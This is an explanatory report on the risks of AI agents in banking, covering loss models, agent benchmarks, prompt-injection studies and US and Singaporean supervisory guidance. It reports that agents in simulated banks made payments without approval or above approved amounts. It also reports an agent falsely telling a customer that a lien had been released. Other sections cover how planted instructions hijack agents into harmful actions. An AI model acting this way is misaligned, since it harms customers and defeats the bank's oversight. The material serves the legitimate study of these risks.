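An employee who reviews a draft letter can catch a mistake before the letter is sent. If an agent makes a mistake in a payment that needs no approval, the money is gone before anyone looks. A simple model can be used to estimate roughly how much the employee's review is worth.

Suppose a bank's AI system handles 10,000 requests and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error that takes effect costs £500. If a reviewer catches 90% of the 100 errors, 10 take effect and the bank loses £5,000. Without a reviewer, all 100 take effect and the bank loses £50,000, even though the system is just as accurate.

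```
loss = requests × error rate × share of errors missed × cost per error
```

A 90% catch rate is optimistic. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the hidden faults in their code, and Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. At those rates, the bank would lose about £30,000 or £43,000. These aren't forecasts, because checking code differs from checking payments, but the bank could still lose most of the money if its review is weak.

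The model also leaves out the cost of the review. At three minutes per request, the review takes 500 hours, which costs £15,000 at £30 an hour. That is worth paying when the review prevents £45,000 of losses. If each error cost only £100, the review would prevent £9,000 of losses and the bank would save money by dropping it.

The least realistic assumption is probably that errors are independent. If they are, the bank can expect roughly 80 to 120 errors in almost every batch of 10,000. But suppose there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes the system get every request wrong, and that it otherwise makes no errors. The average loss is still £50,000, but the bank loses nothing 99 times out of 100 and £5 million the other time. A reviewer is worth far more in this case, because she would notice that the first few requests were all wrong and stop the system.

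### Errors over a long task

Agents often take many steps to handle one request. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of finishing *n* steps without an error is 0.99 to the power of *n*. That gives about 82% for a 20-step task and 61% for a 50-step task.

In practice, errors tend to cluster in harder tasks. An agent might make no errors on nine tasks out of ten and get one step in ten wrong on the rest. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but about 91% of 20-step tasks and 90% of 50-step tasks finish without an error.

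Customer-service tests show this clustering. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 tasks at a simulated financial firm, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a transaction. The agents had to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents and make an average of 9.5 tool calls per task. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an agent with that success rate would complete a task four times in a row about 0.4% of the time, but the best result was 13.4%. Agents must therefore have completed some tasks fairly consistently and almost always failed others. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of support for online shoppers, shows the same pattern. GPT-4o succeeded on 44% of single attempts and succeeded three times in a row 17% of the time, compared with the 8.5% expected if attempts were independent.

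If an agent that is 99% reliable per step notices and corrects half of its errors in time, it becomes in effect 99.5% reliable, and would finish 78% of 50-step tasks correctly instead of 61%. But it can't recover equally well from every error. It can reread a balance it has misread, but it may not be able to get back a payment sent to the wrong person. An uncorrected error can also spread, as when a wrong loan balance ends up in the payment, the customer's letter and the bank's records.

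Newer models do better on the banking test. Artificial Analysis' undated leaderboard, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, lists a top score of 51.3%, about twice the best result from March 2026. On a related test of telecoms support, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3%. A bank therefore can't assume an agent that does well at one kind of customer service will do well at another.

### What agents got wrong in simulated banks

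*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested more recent models on work closer to a bank's back office. Four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) each attempted 50 tasks eight times in two simulated banks. The tasks included settling loans, paying suppliers and dividing up a partnership's assets. In half the tasks, the agent also dealt with a simulated colleague who supplied information, approved actions and changed instructions. Full success rates ranged from 34% to 55%, depending on the model and the type of task.

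Many of the failures came after the agent had made an acceptable decision. In the tasks without a colleague, the agents made an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them. A system that only gave advice would have succeeded in those 173 cases.

Some agents also acted without permission. On nine tasks that required approval for a payment or other financial action, agents took the action in 255 attempts. In 31 of these they had no approval, in five they exceeded the approved amount, and in another five they paid $20.47 too little. One agent transferred $51,800 after reading that its revised request was still pending. It had approval for only $43,650. Grok broke none of the approval rules in 67 attempts, though it had the lowest full success rate on the tasks without a colleague.

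The simulated banks relied on the agents to wait for approval. The payment system described earlier, which rejects any request without a matching approval, would have blocked these payments. It would not have caught an agent that incorrectly divided $40,000 among three partners. In 15 attempts, one partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little, although the total was correct to the cent.

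The models also differed in predictability. On the 25 tasks with a colleague, Grok succeeded at least once on 22 but completed none of them on all eight attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at least once on only 14, but completed five of those every time. A bank might well prefer the second pattern, because it can find out which tasks the agent does reliably and use it only for those. An agent that succeeds only some of the time could pass the bank's test and then fail in use.

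An agent can also reach the right result through a faulty process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking and five other regulated fields. It checked separately whether the agent achieved what the customer needed and whether it followed the required process. In banking, agents reached the right result in 94% of runs, but only 6% of runs also passed the process check.

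US rules let a bank ask for written confirmation when a customer reports an unauthorised transaction by phone. The bank must then tell the customer about the requirement and where to send the confirmation. An agent could file the dispute correctly but never tell the customer this. A reviewer who looked only at the filed dispute would miss such failures.

The 6% does not measure the share of runs that complied with the law. Software engineers reviewed the process requirements, a run failed if it missed a single requirement, and another AI model judged much of the conversation. An expert agreed with 88% of that model's verdicts on 120 conversations, but the researchers had used those same conversations to develop the judge. Yu and colleagues describe the failures as potential violations, not legal findings.

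All these tests used simulated customers or colleagues, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that customers played by language models are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. In Bank-World, for example, a customer wanted to keep some money for payroll and use the rest to pay down a debt, but had not said how much to keep. One agent put the full $10,105.91 into his operating account without asking, and the simulated bank manager told it to "leave it". A real manager might have phoned the customer, who wanted only $6,000 in that account.

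### Teams of agents

A bank may split a job among several agents. For example, one may check the customer, another may check the payee and a third may release the payment. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. The teams usually did worse on safety.

In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice. They compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower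 than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five points or less for the remaining two.

On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. When teams wrote consulting proposals, the gap was clearest for an older model, Opus 4.1. A bank therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

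Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group expects someone else to act. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program and find the harm it would cause, and less likely to fix the harm when they did find it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

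Neither reviewing each other's work nor sharing a group chat reliably helped the agents. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and none of its tasks involved moving money, but the payment example has the same weakness. The first two agents could each do their checks properly, and the third could release the payment, without any of them assessing whether the evidence as a whole made sense.

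### How often attacks succeed

The loss model treats errors as accidents, so it doesn't account for an attacker who can choose the most valuable target and try again after a failure. If the attacker plants an instruction in a document, a drafting assistant that follows it may produce a strange letter, which an employee can throw away, while an agent that follows it may send money.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The attackers could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the researchers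 treat these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as the frequency of real-world attacks.

Attack success rates vary more in financial simulations. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that could change the databases of 31 simulated financial services. Average success rates ranged from 6.7% to 50% across ten models, most of them from 2025. The study tried eight techniques against each weakness. Even for the model with the 6.7% average, at least one technique worked against 26% of the weaknesses. That is about four times the average rate, though below the 43% expected from eight independent attempts. A bank should therefore ask how often an agent would fail against a persistent attacker, as well as against a single attempt.

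Attacks on a payment agent rarely succeeded in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), which collected 4,371 attacks from a contest with cash prizes and replayed them against 14 models. In the settings where the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients, it sent money to someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18%). With a separate program checking every payment, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. Uchibeke's company sells such checks, and a program that compares recipients with a list ought to stop payments to anyone not on it. The program wasn't simply blocking everything, since it also let through more than 25,000 permitted payments.

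These rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success. Models have also improved. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. For the later Opus 5, the rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

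In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into the chat well, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A bank's agent reads outside content all day. If it processes a million customer documents a year and 1,000 of them contain attacks, a 0.5% success rate means about five successful attacks, each of which might target the largest payment the agent can make.

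### Speed: Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Speed adds to losses because a fault can do more damage before anyone notices it. If each wrong payment loses the bank £500, a clerk who makes 20 payments an hour and gets 1% of them wrong will lose it an average of £100 an hour. An agent with the same error rate that makes 10,000 payments an hour will lose it an average of £50,000 an hour.

Fast automated systems were dangerous long before language models. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty automated trading on 1 August 2012.

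Knight was installing new code on the system that sent its orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When customers' orders arrived with a signal meant for the new code, the signal started Power Peg on that server instead. The function had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the function, so it didn't stop. The system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders.

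People had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

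While the system was still trading, the staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders started the old function on those servers too. A bank could easily make a similar mistake with a malfunctioning agent by trying to repair it before cutting off its write access.

The SEC concluded that a second technician's check could have prevented the incident. It also faulted Knight for having no automatic control that would stop orders once the firm reached a set amount of risk. Such a control would have limited the damage even if nobody understood the fault. Automatic controls did limit the damage in Citigroup's incident ten years later. The SEC's order is strong evidence about speed and missing controls, but not about how often an AI agent would go wrong, because Knight's software followed fixed code.

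### Payments that are hard to reverse

An error costs more when it can't be reversed, however slowly the system works. In the loss model, the bank loses £500 per error after any attempt to recover the money. If it could recover 80% of that £500, the 100 unreviewed errors would cost £10,000 instead of £50,000.

When Citibank mistakenly paid Revlon's lenders, some of them refused to return the money. The payment was hard to reverse even though it was not made unusually fast. If an AI agent had made the same mistake, the bank would have had to recover the money from the same lenders.

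In one Bank-World task, the agent had to pay two suppliers instalments of $6,720 and $4,760. In five of eight attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 instead paid the full remaining balance on their contracts, overpaying by $21,320 each time. A wrong figure in a draft would have taken seconds to correct. A real bank would need the suppliers to agree to return the excess, or would have to bear the cost of paying early until the remaining instalments fell due.

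Mistakes can be harder to fix when they are found late, and agents sometimes cause the delay themselves. In another task, an agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on his truck, when it had only asked a colleague to do so. If the colleague never acted on the request, the customer would have had no reason to follow up until he needed the papers. Galletti also warns that problems can compound if an agent keeps acting within a bank's systems after taking an unexpected action.

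The experiments don't measure how much money banks recover after an agent's mistakes, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### The same mistake at many firms

Similar behaviour across firms can turn one firm's problem into a problem for the financial system. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, it is practically impossible for all ten banks to have one on the same day. If the banks all use the same model and a fault in it causes the failures, all ten will fail together on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. But a bank in trouble can often borrow from a healthy bank or sell assets to it, and when all ten fail together, there might be no healthy bank among them.

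Trading has a similar problem. If many firms' agents read the same news and decide to sell, they may find few buyers. The price could then fall and lead other agents to sell. This can happen even if no agent makes a mistake, and each decision might look sensible to the firm that made it.

Bank-World provides some evidence that models from different developers can fail in the same way. In one task, the agent had to refund a merchant for two returned items and charge two processing fees. All four models made the mistake of deducting the fees from the refunds and then charging them again, which happened in 27 of 32 attempts. In another task, the models miscalculated how much the bank could pay its customer's suppliers in all 32 attempts. A bank that used one company's model to check another's might therefore get less protection than it expected.

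The evidence on whether the same attacks work against different models is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of their 41 scenarios, but contestants could adapt a successful attack to other models, which may have inflated the overlap. Uchibeke found much less overlap. Of 2,809 attacks, only 73 got any model to make a forbidden payment, and only one succeeded against as many as five of the 14 models.

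These tests don't measure what would happen in a market. Their agents had the same instructions and tools, while real banks differ in their data, policies and limits. A confusing task could also lead several people to make the same mistake. At Knight, one firm's fault was enough to move prices. Its trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. The SEC's order shows how one firm's automated trading can affect others, but it isn't evidence that several firms' systems will fail together.

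Supervisors are preparing for the possibility anyway. In October 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). It also reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relied on unnamed sources, some of whom raised cyberattacks as well as rogue agents, so it is better evidence of what worries supervisors than of how likely a crisis is. The Bank of England's warning about market volatility a month later also concerned a risk, not an event that had already happened.

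### Where agents could reduce losses

People make mistakes as well, so a bank has to compare an agent with the staff and procedures it would replace. If clerks get 3% of the 10,000 requests wrong and their colleagues catch half of the errors, the bank loses £75,000. With an unsupervised agent that gets 1% wrong, it would lose £50,000. The agent might also be better at routine copying and matching, where boredom leads people to make mistakes.

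Speed can prevent losses too. If a thief spent £200 every ten minutes on a stolen card, about £2,400 would be gone by the time an analyst reached the alert two hours later. An agent that blocked the card within a minute might limit the loss to the first £200.

These are good arguments, but the evidence for them is thin. Bank-World, CXBench and *τ-Knowledge* compare models with one another, so they can't show whether an experienced clerk would do better. At Knight, a technician missed a server and staff ignored 97 emails, which shows that people overlook things but not that an agent would have noticed them. A short script comparing the code on the eight servers would have found the missing update in 2012. Banks also used machine-learning models to detect fraud long before they had agents, so agents may help mostly with what happens after the alert.

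The case for an agent is stronger where its mistakes are easy to undo. A bank can usually lift a mistaken hold on a payment within hours, although a hold could still cause a customer to lose a house purchase. If the average mistaken hold costs £5, an agent that can place holds but not release payments could get 1,000 of the 10,000 requests wrong and lose £5,000, the same amount as the system with a careful reviewer. That is ten times as many errors as in the original example.

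## Why bank supervisors treat agents differently from predictive models

US supervisors developed model risk management because banks relied on fallible models long before they had agents. Model risk management suits a model that estimates a probability, because the bank can eventually compare the estimate with what happened. An agent that lowers a credit limit is harder to test this way. In 2026 the federal supervisors left agents out of their model guidance, and the OCC later wrote a separate framework for its examiners.

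### How a bank tests an estimate

In the missed-payments example, a scoring model gave a customer a 12% chance of defaulting within a year. Before the bank uses such a model, reviewers check its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the method suits the job. They ask why income and repayment history should predict default, and whether the training data came from similar customers. A model trained only on years of low unemployment may have learned little about recessions.

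Outcome testing compares the estimates with results. If the model gave 1,000 customers a 12% chance of default, the bank would expect about 120 of them to default. If defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between about 100 and 140, so 180 would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. But a recession can push many customers into default together, so the reviewers would check whether defaults also rose at other lenders. They would also check the ranking, since customers with a 12% estimate should default more often than those with 3%.

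The bank keeps testing the model after launch by monitoring it. It takes a year to find out who defaulted, so the bank also watches for earlier signs of trouble, such as a change in the kind of people applying or credit officers overriding more scores.

Independent challenge means that people who didn't build the model and don't benefit from its launch try to find its faults. They need enough expertise to understand the model and enough authority to stop it. They might build a simpler model from the same data and investigate where the two models' outputs differ.

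### What carries over to an agent

Now suppose the bank wants to launch the agent that can lower the customer's limit and set up a repayment plan. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's article on the April 2026 guidance, argues that a bank can reuse much of its monitoring and governance, including its policies and independent audit. But an agent takes actions, and the guidance assumes that a model produces an estimate. An accuracy test doesn't establish whether an action is "authorized, reversible and bounded". The distinction is sound, although a vendor has an interest in persuading banks that they need something new.

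The bank can add the agent to its existing list of models and record its purpose and owner. The review of conceptual soundness applies only in part, because no financial theory connects a language model's billions of parameters to the right repayment plan, and the supplier may not disclose the training data. Reviewers can still examine the system around the model, including whether the agent needs permission to change limits at all, whether ordinary code calculates the affordable payment, and what happens if a tool times out.

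Outcome testing is what changes most between predictive models and agents. A bank can check a default prediction against whether the customer defaulted, but several repayment plans might be reasonable for the same customer. An agent can also reach a good result by a faulty process, as many agents did in CXBench.

The agent's actions also affect what happens next. An old case file might record that a clerk offered the customer a plan at £80 a month and that she kept up the payments. If the agent offers £110 in a test, the bank can't tell from the file whether she would have kept up those payments. A scoring model has a milder form of this problem, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but with an agent the problem can arise at every step.

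The bank therefore has to run the agent in a simulated environment and inspect each tool call as well as the final result. It also has to run each case several times, because the agent may succeed once and fail the next time.

Even a large number of clean runs gives limited assurance about rare mistakes. Suppose the agent makes no forbidden transfers in *n* independent runs. The highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from a short calculation:

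```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3 / n
```

If an agent makes no forbidden transfers in 300 test runs, its true rate of forbidden transfers could still be as high as 1%, or 100 in 10,000 requests. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 clean runs. Even those would cover only the kinds of cases its testers had thought of, and an attacker would look for others. A limit built into the payment system doesn't depend on this evidence. With an agent, the bank therefore has to rely less on validation than it would with a scoring model, and more on permissions and limits.

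Banks have to monitor agents as they do predictive models, but they have to catch problems much faster. A scoring model that drifts for a month may lead to some bad loans, while a faulty payment agent can do serious damage within minutes. The bank also has to watch for changes it didn't make. Its own scoring model changes only when its staff alter it, but a supplier may update a language model that the bank uses over the internet.

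The people who independently challenge an agent still need to have no stake in its launch, but they have to understand access controls and software as well as statistics. Comparison with a rival system is less useful than it is for predictive models, because two agents may take different routes that are both acceptable, or may make the same mistake, as models from four developers did in Bank-World.

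| Part of model risk management | For a model that estimates default | For an agent that changes accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Do the method and data suit the purpose? | Do the tools, permissions and limits suit the purpose? |
| Outcome testing | Compare estimates with later defaults | Run simulated cases repeatedly, and check every action and the final result |
| Monitoring | Track accuracy and changes in the customers scored | Track actions as they happen, with a way to stop them |
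| Independent challenge | Statisticians test assumptions and build a rival model | Reviewers also try to make the agent exceed its authority |

### The April 2026 guidance and its exclusion

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk management in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017 with technical changes. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

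The new text keeps the main parts of the older approach, including conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and governance. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The text sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following it.

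The guidance excludes both generative and agentic AI, so it treats an assistant that drafts letters the same as an agent that changes accounts. The exclusion also leaves some processes only partly covered. If an agent gets a default probability from the bank's scoring model and then lowers a customer's credit limit, the guidance presumably still applies to the score but not to the agent's decision to lower the limit. An ordinary program that lowers limits by fixed rules may also fall outside the guidance, because it may not meet the guidance's definition of a model.

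Critics disagreed about how much the gap mattered. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that every existing department, from procurement to internal audit, must help govern agents and update assumptions made before machines acted unprompted. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* is more practical, advising banks to build their programmes "around the risk, not the footnote", because the old principles of knowing the risk and where an output goes still apply. These views are compatible, since a bank can follow those principles without new guidance, but two banks that do so may end up with very different controls, and neither will know in advance how an examiner will judge them.

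The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as planned in May, and the agencies appear not to have published it by early December.

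### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC moved first on its own, publishing Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026 with a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI in everyday business. The title is misleading because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that US law already defined as artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites an executive order from the autumn of 2026 for the term. An "SI agent" in the framework is therefore what most people would call an AI agent, and it need not be especially intelligent. The OCC says it prepared the framework with AI assistance and that a human reviewed and approved the text.

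The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance excludes. The framework has 16 components grouped under six pillars. The last column of the table below shows how each pillar applies to the savings agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | For the savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Transfers between the customer's own accounts, up to £1,000 without asking her |
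| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | A missed rent payment or an overdraft charge |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The transfer limits and the separate program that checks each request |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | An owner, and staff who can suspend the agent |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain and recover from a failure while critical services continue | Removing the agent's write access while customers make transfers in the app |
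| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test results, the audit trail and internal audit's findings |

Some components belong to more than one pillar. Cybersecurity, for example, is part of both control and resilience, because a bank wants to keep attackers out and to recover if one gets in.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), an account of the framework by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes what a bank might record before launching an agent, including what the agent is for and not for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, which actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. This record is close to a written statement of delegated authority. The bank might update it after any material change, which would presumably include giving the agent a new tool.

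The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. These roughly match the approver and the observer in Feng and colleagues' scale, although the OCC expects its monitor to do more than read a log. The practical ability to intervene is hard to ensure when a system is fast. If an agent makes 10,000 payments an hour and an employee needs two minutes to notice a fault and stop it, about 330 payments will have gone out by then, so the bank would also need an automatic stop.

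Model risk management remains part of the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, some of its principles may be instructive, but a bank may adjust how often and how independently it tests a system based on the consequences of failure and how quickly the system changes. The bank may also allow for outputs that vary between runs and for models that a supplier continuously updates. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A bank that followed this advice would not accept an agent that was right 99% of the time if the other 1% included the bank's largest payments.

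The framework is not binding and is formally addressed to examiners, not banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should tailor their work to a bank's size and the importance of each AI use. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because an agent's mistake is still an operational, compliance or credit problem. Banks will probably still read the framework closely to prepare for their examiners' questions, and Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) observes that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind.

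### Consequence, transfer of agency and oversight

The framework's central principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC suggests classifying a system by those consequences, by "transfer of agency" and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. Transfer of agency seems to mean how much of the choosing and acting staff have handed to the system.

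According to the OCC, a simple rule-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Suppose a program with 20 lines of rules and no language model pays any supplier invoice that matches an order. If a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details, the program will send that supplier's payments to the fraudster, and the bank may not recover the money. A far more advanced model that drafts internal memos could invent a figure, but an employee has a chance to notice it before anyone relies on the memo.

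The program in this example might well not be a "model" under the April guidance, and it wouldn't count as AI under the EU's AI Act if people had written all its rules. An examiner doesn't have to settle either question to ask what the program can do and what happens if it goes wrong. This approach also covers the chatbot that gave a false answer about a mortgage fee, because it takes harm to customers into account.

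A bank that follows this principle would reconsider an agent's classification when it gives the agent a payment tool, even if the model stays the same. Replacing the model with a more capable one would matter less, because a model's sophistication is a poor measure of risk compared with the consequences of the agent's actions. But sophistication can affect how likely those consequences are. A more capable model may find a way around a refusal that stopped its predecessor, as the fraud agent might by adding a payee to the trusted list.

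Counting human oversight in the classification can also lead a bank to remove the oversight that justified it. Suppose a bank classifies its invoice agent as low-risk because a clerk approves each payment. If the bank then drops the clerk's approval because low-risk systems need less review, it has removed the reason for the low classification. Banks' standard way to avoid this is to assess the risk before controls (inherent risk) and again after them (residual risk). The inherent risk should determine how much oversight the agent needs. The residual risk indicates whether that oversight is enough, provided the clerk actually checks the invoices.

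### Sorting agents into risk tiers

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers, so that a bank can apply stricter controls to the higher tiers. Morrison Foerster lists these factors for classifying a use of AI: decision consequence, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance (where the system and its data come from), permission scope and interdependencies. A bank might classify a use before launch and again after material changes.

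How the bank combines the factors can matter as much as which ones it chooses. Suppose it scored each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the riskiest, and averaged the scores. The scores below, for the two systems in the OCC's example, are invented.

| Factor | Rule-based payment program | Internal drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision consequence | 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 5 | 1 |
| Customer and financial impact | 5 | 2 |
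| Autonomy | 5 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 1 | 5 |
| Difficulty of explaining outputs | 1 | 5 |
| Uncertain provenance | 1 | 5 |
| Breadth of permissions | 1 | 2 |
| Dependence on other systems | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.8** | **2.9** |

The drafting model comes out slightly riskier, which is the opposite of the OCC's conclusion. Averaging the scores lets the payment program's simplicity offset its ability to send money the bank can't recover. The bank could avoid this by letting the most serious consequence set a minimum tier, whatever the other scores, which would put the payment program in the top tier. The drafting model's sensitive data would still justify strict access controls, but these differ from payment controls.

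Risk tiers can also hide differences between systems in the same tier. An agent that places small trades all day and one that makes a single large loan payment each month might both be rated "high risk". The trading agent needs an automatic stop and a limit on its total position, while the loan agent may need little more than a careful approver with enough time to review the payment. Examiners can use tiers to decide where to look first, but the bank still has to choose controls that suit what each agent does.

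### State examiners and Singapore

State agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published an AI playbook in September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's framework. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

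The playbook and the framework are both tools for examiners that sort uses of AI by risk. But they apply to different banks, so two banks in the same town could buy the same agent and face different questions about it. State-chartered banks also answer to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and neither agency joined the OCC in issuing the November framework. A supplier that sells one payment agent to all these banks would benefit from preparing a single file of evidence on the agent's permissions, tests and failures.

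The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises the country's whole financial sector. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, and it consulted on them until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of model, so it avoids a gap like the one the US agencies created in April. Firms would judge how much each use of AI matters by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. Complexity counts for more here than in the OCC's central principle, although reliance is close to the OCC's concern with transfer of agency. Firms would have 12 months to adjust once the guidelines were final. MAS also works with financial firms on Project MindForge, which has produced a toolkit for managing AI risk.

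MAS guidelines are not law either, and breaching them is not an offence. But MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's overall risk. That is firmer than the US model guidance, under which supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for not following it.

### Flexible guidance or binding rules

The best argument for flexible guidance is that nobody yet knows which controls on agents work best. The OCC intends to update its framework regularly. A detailed rule written in early 2026 might have required a person to approve every agent action, just before Anthropic found that testers in its experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. Legislators would then have had to amend the rule, while the OCC can revise its framework with a new bulletin. Flexible guidance can also suit both a small bank whose only agent sorts emails and a large one whose agents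 make payments.

Banks have asked for this kind of flexibility. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade body, urged the federal government to promote a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to managing models and suppliers. It also wanted the agencies to improve their staff's knowledge of AI in order to relieve what it called "ungrounded concerns". Finally, it asked them to let banks share some supervisory information with the suppliers who have to help answer examiners' questions. This last request is practical, since a bank may be unable to explain a supplier's model without the supplier's help. The association represents firms that would bear the cost of stricter rules, so its view of which concerns are ungrounded deserves some caution.

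Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. The OCC released its framework six weeks after their September warning, which closed part of the gap in guidance. But much of the framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and a bank that launches a payment agent with no spending limit does not breach it.

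Even without a specific rule, the OCC expects banks to operate safely and soundly and to obey the law, whatever technology they use, and it can take action against unsafe practices. But the bank and its examiner may argue about whether a control is necessary until a loss settles the question. Flexible guidance can also give banks less relief than it seems to. If they treat each "may" as a "must" to be safe, they bear much of the burden of a rule without its certainty.

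At the time of Knight Capital's failure in 2012, the SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Knight broke the rule and paid a $12 million penalty. The rule didn't prevent Knight's trading losses, but it gave the SEC a clear basis for enforcement without defining AI or prescribing how a firm should test its software. The rule applied because Knight's system could send orders to an exchange.

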